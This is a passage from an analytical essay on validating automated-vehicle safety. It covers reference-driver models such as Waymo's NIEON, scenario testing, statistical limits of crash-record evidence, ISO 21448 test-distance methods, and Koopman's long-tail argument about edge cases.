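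A sharp boundary between preventable and unpreventable collisions ignores that a good driver may crash in one situation and not in a nearly identical one. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) therefore estimates the probability that a skilled, attentive driver would collide, and counts a collision as preventable if that probability is below one half. In the simulations, this driver collides in about 2 in 1,000 cut-ins and about 0.8 in 1,000 cases where the car in front brakes.

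### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a sober person who is always looking at the danger, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists. Waymo fitted its reaction time to recordings of real drivers, so it reacts sooner when a danger becomes obvious quickly and later when it develops gradually. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022), NIEON can brake at 8.3 metres per second squared and reaches that level in under 0.3 seconds. It can also swerve, which the Regulation 157 drivers cannot. Waymo simulates braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, then uses whichever has the best outcome, whereas a real driver would have to guess which to choose.

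In its collision avoidance testing, Waymo compares its system with NIEON in emergencies that another road user starts. Engineers begin with combinations of road users, road layouts and manoeuvres that could lead to a conflict in the ODD. They check these against crash databases, recordings of human driving and Waymo's own logs, and add complications such as a blocked view or low sun. Most tests replay sensor data from events staged on a closed track, sometimes with the other road user's speed or position altered to make the conflict more urgent. Others are fully synthetic.

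The engineers concentrate on scenarios of medium difficulty, because a scenario that NIEON always passes or always fails cannot separate a good system from a mediocre one. To check the scenarios selected for a group, they vary NIEON's reaction time and test whether its failure rate changes by a statistically significant amount. If it doesn't, they add scenarios to the group.

The test scores results by group, because even a very good system will do worse than NIEON in some variations. Each safety group covers one type of conflict with one type of road user, such as a vehicle cutting across from the side. In each group, the system must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON. The same requirement applies to two broad categories, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. A collision counts as a serious injury event if the estimated chance of serious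 injury is at least 5% for people in vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo tested its system on more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 safety groups, and the system met the criterion. Kusano and colleagues do not publish the score for each group, so outsiders cannot see how close any group came to failing. The scenario catalogue was also still growing, since 106 of 419 simulated collisions from test drives matched no scenario in it.

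These results don't give a crash rate, because Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they happen. The system can also pass a group of scenarios despite hitting a pedestrian whom NIEON would have avoided, as long as it does better elsewhere in the group. Scoring by group is stricter than taking a single average over all driving but weaker than the original rule, under which every preventable collision is a failure.

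### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Waymo has also tested its system in simulations of fatal crashes. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) covers the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Outside experts reconstructed the events from police reports, photographs and other records. Waymo then put its software in place of one of the drivers in 72 crashes, trying both roles where possible, which produced 91 simulations.

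In 52 of these, the software replaced the road user who had started the conflict, and it avoided all 52 collisions by not making the original mistake. In the other 39, it replaced the road user who had to respond, and it avoided 32. Three of the seven remaining collisions were hits from behind that it could not have avoided.

The 2022 study added NIEON to the 36 response cases that were potentially avoidable:

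| Outcome | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided before any emergency arose | 20 | The same 20, by design |
| Emergencies avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk in those 16 | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions in 16 is weak evidence that the system reacts better than NIEON, although the system's injury risk was also lower in every case where either crashed. The first row matters more. Most of the avoided collisions never became emergencies, because the software drove at the speed limit, kept its distance or slowed early. The comparison with NIEON doesn't measure that part, because NIEON takes over only when the emergency begins and starts from the speed and position Waymo's software chose.

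### "Competent and careful" in 2026

Regulators have adopted the competent driver as a standard without agreeing on how to model one. The new UN regulation on automated driving systems, which covers more than lane keeping, requires them to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. On 31 May 2026 Britain proposed that the accompanying guidance should accept both reference drivers and lists of good driving behaviours, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A fuller version, summarised in a later GlobalAutoRegs entry with the same title, does not presume that any one approach is better. Manufacturers may combine approaches, but they must explain how they apply the concept and allow for national differences. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with quite different ideas of a competent driver, and the approval authority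 would have to judge each explanation on its merits.

Britain has chosen to base its rules on behaviours. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires principles that aim for safety equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers. On 17 June, the Department for Transport published a draft of ten principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Vehicles should, for example, follow traffic law, respond to hazards proactively, adapt to road and weather conditions, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent" rather than "higher" and contains no numerical target.

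The department gives practical reasons for leaving numbers out. British trials are too small to show a statistically significant difference in crashes, collision data are unreliable in some police areas, and crash figures arrive too late to inform the first authorisation. It also found that people tend to describe careful driving as a set of behaviours. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems. Its benchmark would be a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner.

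The department expects that vehicles showing these behaviours will, taken together, be as safe as careful and competent drivers. Passing a driving test wouldn't establish this, because a car can anticipate hazards well on hundreds of test drives and still miss one child in 50,000. Behavioural principles still have an advantage over a reference driver like NIEON, because an examiner can mark a car down for approaching a school too fast even if nothing happens.

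The public is divided on how high the standard should be. When an earlier government proposed the same benchmark, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. In a 2025 call for evidence, some respondents thought it too low for machines with such capable sensors, while others worried that a higher one would delay the benefits. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade association techUK supports both the benchmark and the use of behaviours, but asks for more guidance on how to apply them. Its members would benefit from flexible rules, but the request is reasonable because the principles are so general. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the National Law Review, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect.

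### Which competent driver?

Results can depend heavily on the choice of reference driver. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares several models in the same 3,620 simulated cut-ins. The competent-and-careful driver model crashed 538 times, a model based on Regulation 157 crashed 349 times, and a model following Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules for keeping a safe distance, crashed 266 times. Using the first model instead of the third would excuse about twice as many collisions.

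Olleja and colleagues compared both driver models in Regulation 157 with real people. They took 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving, removed the human driver's braking, and let each model respond instead. The first model generally braked later than the people had and crashed in three of the 38 events. The second, which brakes gently at first and harder as the danger grows, started braking much earlier than the people had, possibly because it overreacts to small sideways movements. The sample contained only events in which the human drivers had avoided a collision, which weakens the three crashes as evidence against the first model. Its generally later braking is harder to dismiss, because the model is supposed to represent a careful driver.

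Defenders of reference drivers can reply that these are errors in particular models, which engineers can correct. Olleja and colleagues recommend testing the models against real near-crashes in every type of scenario they are meant to cover. The dispute is then about measurable quantities, such as reaction times, whereas no experiment can show that a scenario should get 2% of a risk budget. This reply seems right for cut-ins on motorways, but fitting a credible driver model to a crowded city junction will be much harder.

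### What human limits excuse

In the cut-in example, a collision at a gap of 15 metres counts as unpreventable because the reference driver needs 21 metres to avoid one. A machine with a total reaction time of 0.3 seconds needs only 12.5 metres, so the standard would excuse a collision the machine could have avoided. The Japanese association replies that its reference driver already outperforms most real drivers, who get distracted or hesitate, and that the system must still reduce the harm from collisions it cannot avoid.

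Britain's Department for Transport says that nobody has defined a measurable standard above "careful and competent". But a regulator could define one by shortening a reference driver's reaction time. Waymo already makes this adjustment to its reference driver, NIEON, and uses a stricter setting for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

Careless driving before the emergency is harder to judge. In the Santa Monica collision, a reference driver given the same approach as the car would also have been travelling at 17 mph when the child came into view, although a careful person might have been driving more slowly outside a school. The benchmark can also shift when the software changes. Kusano and colleagues describe a release that braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians but had more simulated collisions than the previous release. It still met the criterion, and its new braking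 had also changed when NIEON began to react.

The Japanese association leaves anticipation out of its evaluation. It gives the example of a vehicle ahead with a load that looks likely to fall, and argues that how a system prepares for this should be left to competition between makers. That is hard to reconcile with the word "careful". Scanlon and colleagues suggest a second reference model for preventing conflicts from arising, which would fill the gap if someone could build a convincing one.

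### Failures no driver would make

A trained perception model may also fail in situations that any driver would handle easily. For instance, it may detect a pedestrian in plain view and the van beside her as a single object. A resulting collision would count as a failure under the rule, but engineers may never find the problem in testing because they choose scenarios that are difficult for people.

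Suppose an emergency comes up once every 1,000 hours, and the reference driver crashes in 10% of emergencies and the ADS in 5%. Over a million hours, the driver has 100 of these collisions and the ADS has 50. Now suppose the ADS also passes ten pedestrians an hour whom any driver would avoid, and hits one in 100,000 of them. That adds 100 collisions, so the ADS is worse overall, with 150 collisions to the driver's 100. A test of 13,000 of these easy encounters would still have an 88% chance of finding no failures.

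The Japanese framework covers part of this problem by adding fog, glare and other perception disturbances to ordinary traffic scenarios. But it derives them from the physics of cameras, radar and laser sensors, and that physics does not predict which unusual coat or posture a neural network will misread. Kusano and colleagues assign easy situations to other parts of Waymo's release process, such as hazard analysis and replaying large amounts of recorded driving with new software.

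Under the zero-failure rule, a maker needs 300,000 encounters without a collision to show that the ADS hits fewer than one in 100,000 of these pedestrians. The maker must also know how often such encounters happen to judge whether one in 100,000 is good enough, so it still needs the exposure estimates that the behavioural rule was supposed to avoid.

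## Relying on the crash record

Engineers can count crashes and divide by the miles driven instead of estimating exposure, listing failures, modeling a competent driver or trusting a simulator. If a car hits a pedestrian because its perception model misreads an unusual coat, the crash counts whether or not anyone had anticipated the problem. Crashes that began with a careless approach to a school count too, although comparison with a reference driver would miss the carelessness. Researchers judged electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking by their effect on crashes, as Waymo points out, and they can judge an ADS the same way.

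The main difficulty is driving enough miles. It is greatest for deaths, because they are the rarest outcome.

### How much driving is enough

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy under test would run for an average of more than a million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

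They also checked whether developers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In data from six programs, the failure rate fell by a roughly constant factor with each bug removed. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs from one of the programs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by a different route. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for *t₀* hours without failure, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is

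t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has even odds of running another 1,000 hours without one. By the same reasoning, it would take a billion failure-free hours to establish even odds that a system will run for a billion more.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this kind of reasoning to cars, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Their figures are for 95% confidence and a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph:

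| What the test should show | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The fleet is safer than human drivers, if its true death rate is 20% lower | 5 billion | 225 years |

The figure in the second row is large because random variation in a count is about the square root of the count. Measuring a rate to within 20% therefore takes about 96 events, which here are deaths. The figure in the third row gives only a 50% chance of success, even if the fleet is 20% safer.

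Larger improvements are easier to detect. Suppose a fleet causes 80% fewer deaths than human drivers. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause three deaths on average and the fleet 0.6, so the fleet would have a 55% chance of having no deaths and passing the test in the first row. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and Kalra and Paddock find that a few million miles can be enough to test the injury rate.

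### The braking example in ISO 21448

An annex to ISO 21448 shows how to turn accident statistics into a test distance. The example is automatic emergency braking that brakes for no reason, so that the car behind may run into it. Betschinske and colleagues set out the steps:

1. Choose a benchmark. Here, false braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions among human drivers.
2. Divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions.
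3. Make the result stricter with a safety factor, and remove collisions that followed justified braking.
4. Apply the zero-failure rule to get the distance the test cars must drive without false braking.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reports 96,452 two-vehicle rear-end collisions in 222 billion miles of human driving, or one per 2.3 million miles. If the makers choose a safety factor of 2 and estimate that half of these collisions followed justified braking, the limit is one false braking event per 9.2 million miles, and the test has to cover 27.6 million miles. Fifty test cars driving 300 miles a day would need five years to cover that distance.

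Most false braking harms nobody, so the annex also allows makers to count only the events that cause a collision. If another car is following closely in 20% of cases, and its driver fails to stop in 10% of those, one false braking event in 50 causes a collision. The limit on false braking then rises to one event per 184,000 miles, and the test shrinks to about 550,000 miles, which fifty cars could drive in five weeks. But if one event in 10 actually causes a collision, the test would need to be five times as long.

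The procedure also covers only one hazardous behaviour, so makers have to repeat it for each of the others. They therefore still need a list of hazardous behaviours, which they would not need with an overall crash count.

### Shortening the test

Betschinske and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Darmstadt, looked for other ways to reduce the driving. They built a model of the ISO 21448 procedure, searched the literature for methods that would shorten it, and worked out where each would fit. They then rated ten methods on four criteria: whether the saving can be calculated, how far the method threatens the validity of the result, whether it is ready to use, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. Eight of the ten did well on the first criterion. The other ratings were more mixed:

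| Method | Validity | Readiness | Works without access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only behaviour that leads to harm | Fair to good | Good | Good |
| Measuring triggers and responses separately | Fair to good | Fair to good | Poor to good |
| Taking credit for redundant channels | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Accepting lower confidence | Poor | Good | Good |
| Sequential testing (analysing results as they arrive) | Fair | Good | Good |
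| Bayesian statistics | Poor to good | Poor to good | Good |
| Choosing routes with more hazards | Poor | Poor | Fair to good |
| Extrapolating from near misses | Poor to good | Fair | Poor to good |
| Simulating the field test | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Testing by scenario | Fair | Fair | Poor to good |

The review concludes that every method has missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace driving on real roads. It acknowledges that the ratings are the team's judgement. The unfavourable verdict is more convincing because Continental funded the work, and as a parts supplier it would save money on shorter tests.

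### What prior evidence would have to show

Bayesian statistics would let makers count what they knew before the test, from design reviews, simulation or earlier products, but they may start out too confident. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to prevent this. Experts give only a claim they can defend, and the analyst assumes the worst about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that experts can rarely be certain of a claim about safety, so a safety case should state how confident they are in it.

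Suppose the makers want to show that the failure rate is below *p* = 10⁻⁷ per hour. Before the test, they have confidence *θ* that it is no higher than *ε* = 10⁻⁸, and they claim nothing more. The worst case is that the rate is exactly *ε* if they are right, and just above *p* if they are wrong, because a system that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to catch. After *t* hours without a failure, their confidence that the rate is below *p* is at least

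θe^(−εt) ÷ [θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt)]

Setting this to 95% gives the length of the test:

| Confidence before the test | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 33 million |
| 90% | 8 million |
| 94% | 2 million |

The ordinary zero-failure rule requires 30 million hours, so the method saves time only if the makers are already quite sure that the system is safe enough. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in their example, where an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours must already believe in that median before testing starts.

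A good track record could justify such confidence. If a development process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90%. But each success would have to be a product with a proven failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, and by the zero-failure rule each proof would take 300 million hours. The products would also have to be similar to the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Conservative Bayesian inference is useful mainly because it requires makers to state how much they are assuming.

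### What the fleets have shown

The crash record has grown since Kalra and Paddock wrote, when Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

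| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

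The ranges come from applying the Poisson model to the crash counts and taking the human rates as exact. They reflect chance variation in those counts, but not error from a poorly chosen comparison group.

Teoh and colleagues provide an outside check. They took the crash reports that companies must file with the US vehicle-safety regulator, from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the 736 incidents. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles. The comparison group was human drivers in police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, again excluding freeways.

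| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Waymo hit another car from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another car hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

A ratio of 0.32 means 68% fewer crashes. Another seven Waymo crashes had an unknown level of injury. Counting all such crashes as injury crashes, for both Waymo and human drivers, still leaves a reduction of about 75%. For pedestrians and cyclists, the intervals range from a large improvement to a clear deterioration. Waymo's later figures, which cover five times the mileage, show a reduction for both groups.

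The comparison group matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo weights its figure towards the dense streets its cars use and adds an allowance for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues use police records for the whole urban area. Against their figure, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be a 47% reduction instead of 90%, but this understates the improvement because dense streets have more crashes and Waymo also counts injuries too minor to be reported to the police. The size of the improvement is still less certain than the narrow ranges suggest.

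Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet mostly shows that automatic braking works. Waymo cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re, conducted with Waymo, that weakens this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human drivers overall.

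Empty cars also explain part of the reduction in injuries. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes.

### Deaths

Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. In the IIHS data, a human-driven vehicle was involved in a fatal crash about once per 45 million miles. (This rate is higher than the national rate of deaths per mile partly because one fatal crash can involve several vehicles.) At the IIHS rate, Waymo would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. It had none, which would happen a third of the time even if its cars were no safer than human drivers.

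Over 271 million miles, the same rate gives about six fatal crashes. Waymo reports three crashes involving serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless some are missing because Waymo could not get the police report. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. The true chance is probably higher, because the human rate includes faster roads than those Waymo mostly used. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but the number of fatal crashes is not yet enough on its own to show one.

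### A bad scenario inside a good average

Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, one of them in a rare scenario. An ADS cuts the other 99 by 68% but has ten times as many crashes in the rare scenario. Its total is

99 × 0.32 + 1 × 10 ≈ 42

which is 58% fewer crashes than the human drivers had. Now suppose that half of the crashes in the rare scenario kill someone, compared with one in 200 of the others. The human drivers cause about one death and the ADS about five. The crash count has improved by more than half while deaths have risen fivefold.

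Analysts could find this problem if they counted the scenario separately. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about two crashes in the rare scenario over 50 million miles, and the ADS would have 20. If the scenario caused one human crash in 10,000, the ADS would probably have none in that distance, despite having ten times the human crash rate in that scenario. A hundred scenarios like that would add about 20 crashes to the total, but analysts would not think to count those scenarios separately.

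Averages can also hide risk that has moved from one group to another. If 80 of 100 serious injuries are to people in vehicles and 20 are to pedestrians, a system that cuts injuries in vehicles by 90% and doubles pedestrian injuries still reduces the total by 52%. Waymo's figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are good evidence against a shift this large in its own fleet. They do not separate children or wheelchair users, and the counts for such small groups would be too low to support firm conclusions.

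Other harms never appear in crash statistics. An opinion piece in Streetsblog lists cases of robotaxis blocking emergency responders or passing school buses. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in Infobae, says that dashboards of overall safety can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases.

### When the software changes

Miles driven on last year's software are weaker evidence about this year's software than miles driven on the new version itself. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and that developers can become confident in a fix only by running the new version for a long time without trouble. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. The pooled record is reasonable evidence that the company's development process has worked well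 so far, but a new release could still be worse. If serious crashes happen about once per 90 million miles, a release that tripled the risk would drive about 30 million miles, on average, before its first serious crash.

New cities raise the same difficulty. IIHS president David Harkey accordingly says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues add that the results may not apply to other companies, none of which publishes enough mileage data for a comparison.

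### Two different questions

Supporters of outcome statistics can accept most of these objections, because a city can still use a crash rate to judge whether replacing human drivers with this fleet has reduced injuries so far. To find out whether the car will stop for a child behind a van, engineers can use a scenario test. Waymo makes the same distinction. It decides whether a release is safe enough beforehand, through its safety case, and uses the crash record afterwards to check its release process.

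This division of labour is sensible, and ISO 21448 supports it. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the standard requires makers to choose test methods that sufficiently cover the relevant scenarios, known and unknown, justify their test routes on the same basis, and keep checking their risk estimate after release. But the formula for the test distance has no term for scenarios. Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2022), in *Aspects to consider while defining acceptance criteria and validation target*, criticise existing methods because they set a distance without minimum requirements for the scenarios within it. Makers who used the formula without justifying their scenario coverage could complete the distance on easy roads.

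A company that has not yet put driverless cars on the road also has no crash record to rely on. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety by test driving before release, and that regulators should write rules they can adapt as evidence arrives. The decision to release the first cars therefore has to rest on other evidence.

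## Whether failures can be listed in advance

Before a company has a crash record, much of its safety evidence comes from testing the car against each item on a list of failures, scenarios or conditions that worry its engineers. Good results are weak evidence if the list leaves out most of what will go wrong on the road. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks no list will ever be complete.

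### The heavy tail

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, considers a car that once per million miles meets an unsafe situation its makers did not think of. Whether testing can make this car safe depends on how many kinds of these situations there are.

Suppose there are *N* kinds, all equally common, so that each comes up once in *N* million miles. After *m* million miles of testing, the share of kinds that engineers have seen at least once is

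1 − e^(−m/N)

If they fix all of those kinds completely, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to e^(m/N) million miles.

Ten million miles of testing produce about ten surprises, however many kinds there are. If there are 10 kinds, engineers will have seen about 63% of them, and fixing those makes surprises nearly three times rarer. If there are 100,000 kinds, engineers will have seen about ten, or 0.01%, and fixing those barely reduces the rate of surprises.

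| Kinds of surprise | Seen after 10 million miles | Miles between surprises after fixes | Seen after 1 billion miles | Miles between surprises after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 2.7 million | Practically all | Practically none left |
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 million | 99.995% | 22 billion |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 1.0001 million | 1% | 1.01 million |

Real traffic presumably produces both common and rare kinds of surprise. Suppose 10 common kinds cause half of the surprises and 100,000 rare kinds cause the rest. After 100 million miles of testing and fixing, surprises are half as frequent as at the start. Another 900 million miles bring almost no further improvement. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman calls this limit a ceiling and warns that it could defeat any simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. A team approaching the ceiling would have seen rapid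 progress and might well expect it to continue.

The numbers of kinds are invented, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The count also depends on how much a single fix covers. Unusual coats are one kind of surprise if training on a hundred of them teaches a model to recognise people in any coat, but thousands of kinds if every coat needs its own examples. Statisticians can estimate the unseen share from how often the same kinds recur, but they first have to decide what counts as the same kind.

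### Why the tail might be heavy

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

Other edge cases involve only things that any decent training set includes, such as people, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the same sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. The right behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

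The number of such combinations grows quickly. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent give 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and 27,405 sets of four. A collision really can need four conditions at once. In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), this could happen only if all of the following were true:

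1. The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

Koopman adds that the world keeps changing and that places have their own customs, such as chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces. He also argues that retraining on an edge case may not fix it, and speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to correct. He thinks makers need to catch only enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, but that this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

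### Listing outcomes instead of causes

The best reply to Koopman is that engineers can list the possible outcomes of failures without listing their causes. A car may hit a pedestrian because of a yellow coat, low sun or a wrong prediction by the planner, but the outcome is the same. The Quantitative Risk Norm covers every collision with a short list of objects and impact speeds.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, apply a similar idea inside the car by pairing a scenario in which a wrong move would cause a crash with the sequences of perception errors that would lead the car to make that move. For a car waiting to turn left, the dangerous errors are failing to detect an oncoming vehicle, or misjudging its position or speed, for long enough that the car starts to turn. The cause of the error, such as glare or a strange paint job, doesn't matter. A detector that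 outputs a list of objects can be wrong in only a few basic ways, so the set of errors to consider stays manageable.

A heavy tail also doesn't prevent measuring the total risk. Waymo had three crashes involving serious injury or death in 271 million miles, so the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below one per 35 million miles. That limit covers such crashes from every cause, listed or not, but only for driving like that in the record.

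An outcome list doesn't give engineers anything specific to fix. To show before release that the car will rarely hit pedestrians, they must either drive the car an enormous distance or test the situations that might cause a collision, which again requires the longer lists.

Outcome lists can also have gaps. Koopman and Widen point out that safety standards focus mainly on crashes, but robotaxis have caused other problems. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Robotaxis have also dragged downed power lines along the street and stopped in large numbers when a concert overloaded the phone network. Engineers can add such outcomes once they know about them, and there are probably far fewer outcomes than causes.

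### How complete each list can be

| Contents of the list | Example | How far engineers can complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | The car hits a pedestrian at 20–30 mph | Fully for collisions, less certainly for other harm |
| Scenarios | A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | Nearly, if the descriptions are broad; not in detail |
| Triggering conditions | Low sun, or a towed truck at an odd angle | Broad categories only; combinations have no practical end |
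| Internal faults of a model | The model has learned to treat yellow objects as road signs | Hardly at all before the fault causes an error |

A list of scenarios is easier to complete when each scenario is broad, but broad scenarios are less helpful for finding faults. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association uses only 58 scenarios to describe traffic between two vehicles, but each covers many variations in speed, light and vehicle appearance. An engineer can run hundreds of tests in which one vehicle cuts in front of another and still miss the variation that causes the perception model to fail.

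The same is true of triggering conditions. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts the inputs that can mislead a perception model into a few classes. The model may have no category for an object, such as a dog crossing the road. Fog or a failing sensor may degrade the image, and a familiar object may look unfamiliar, like an overturned truck. Attackers may paint false lines on the road. The model may also misread an image much like those it was trained on.

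Nearly any misleading input fits into one of these classes, but nobody could list every way a familiar object can look unfamiliar. Ferreira and colleagues also stress that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. Even a complete list of unfamiliar objects would therefore leave out some failures.

Internal faults are the hardest to list because engineers cannot find a neural network's mistaken associations by reading its parameters, as they might find a faulty line of code. To get around this, Salay and Czarnecki suggest what they call a coverage argument, in which developers show that safety-relevant cases are very likely to be either already known or so similar to known ones that the correct label follows automatically. That would answer Koopman's objection, but the evidence would have to come from the same road environment, where the range of possible situations is open-ended.

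### How analysts search for causes

Analysts have several methods for listing causes systematically. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), developed in the chemical industry, applies guide words such as "no", "more", "part of" and "other than" to each element of a system. For computer vision, analysts can follow the light from its source to the object, through the air and the lens, and into the algorithm. "More" light might mean low sun, and "part of" an object might mean a child half hidden by a van. The method works well for optical causes. An analyst could also list "clothing of an unusual colour", but would have no reason to expect yellow to be worse than red.

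Another method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from the losses to avoid and maps who or what controls the vehicle. For each control action, analysts ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, perform it, perform it at the wrong time or continue it for the wrong length of time. For example, pulling over after a collision is dangerous if somebody is under the car, and an analyst can see this without knowing how the person got there. Working out why the car might fail to detect the person is much more open-ended.

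Ferreira and colleagues describe the same difficulty. A HAZOP of an industrial robot yields the goal of not colliding with people, which engineers can turn into a simple check that compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser detects. A HAZOP of a car's emergency brake still yields the goal, but the check is hard to write because a laser alone cannot reliably tell a pedestrian from a vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object would be useless.

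ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in 2024. Under this guidance, developers turn the safety requirements that the vehicle-level analysis assigns to an AI component into requirements for the model and its data. They look for ways the model could violate these requirements, trace them to causes such as gaps in the training data, and add countermeasures. They then write an assurance argument and keep checking it after release. This process makes the search for causes more systematic, but developers still have to think of the causes or find them in data.

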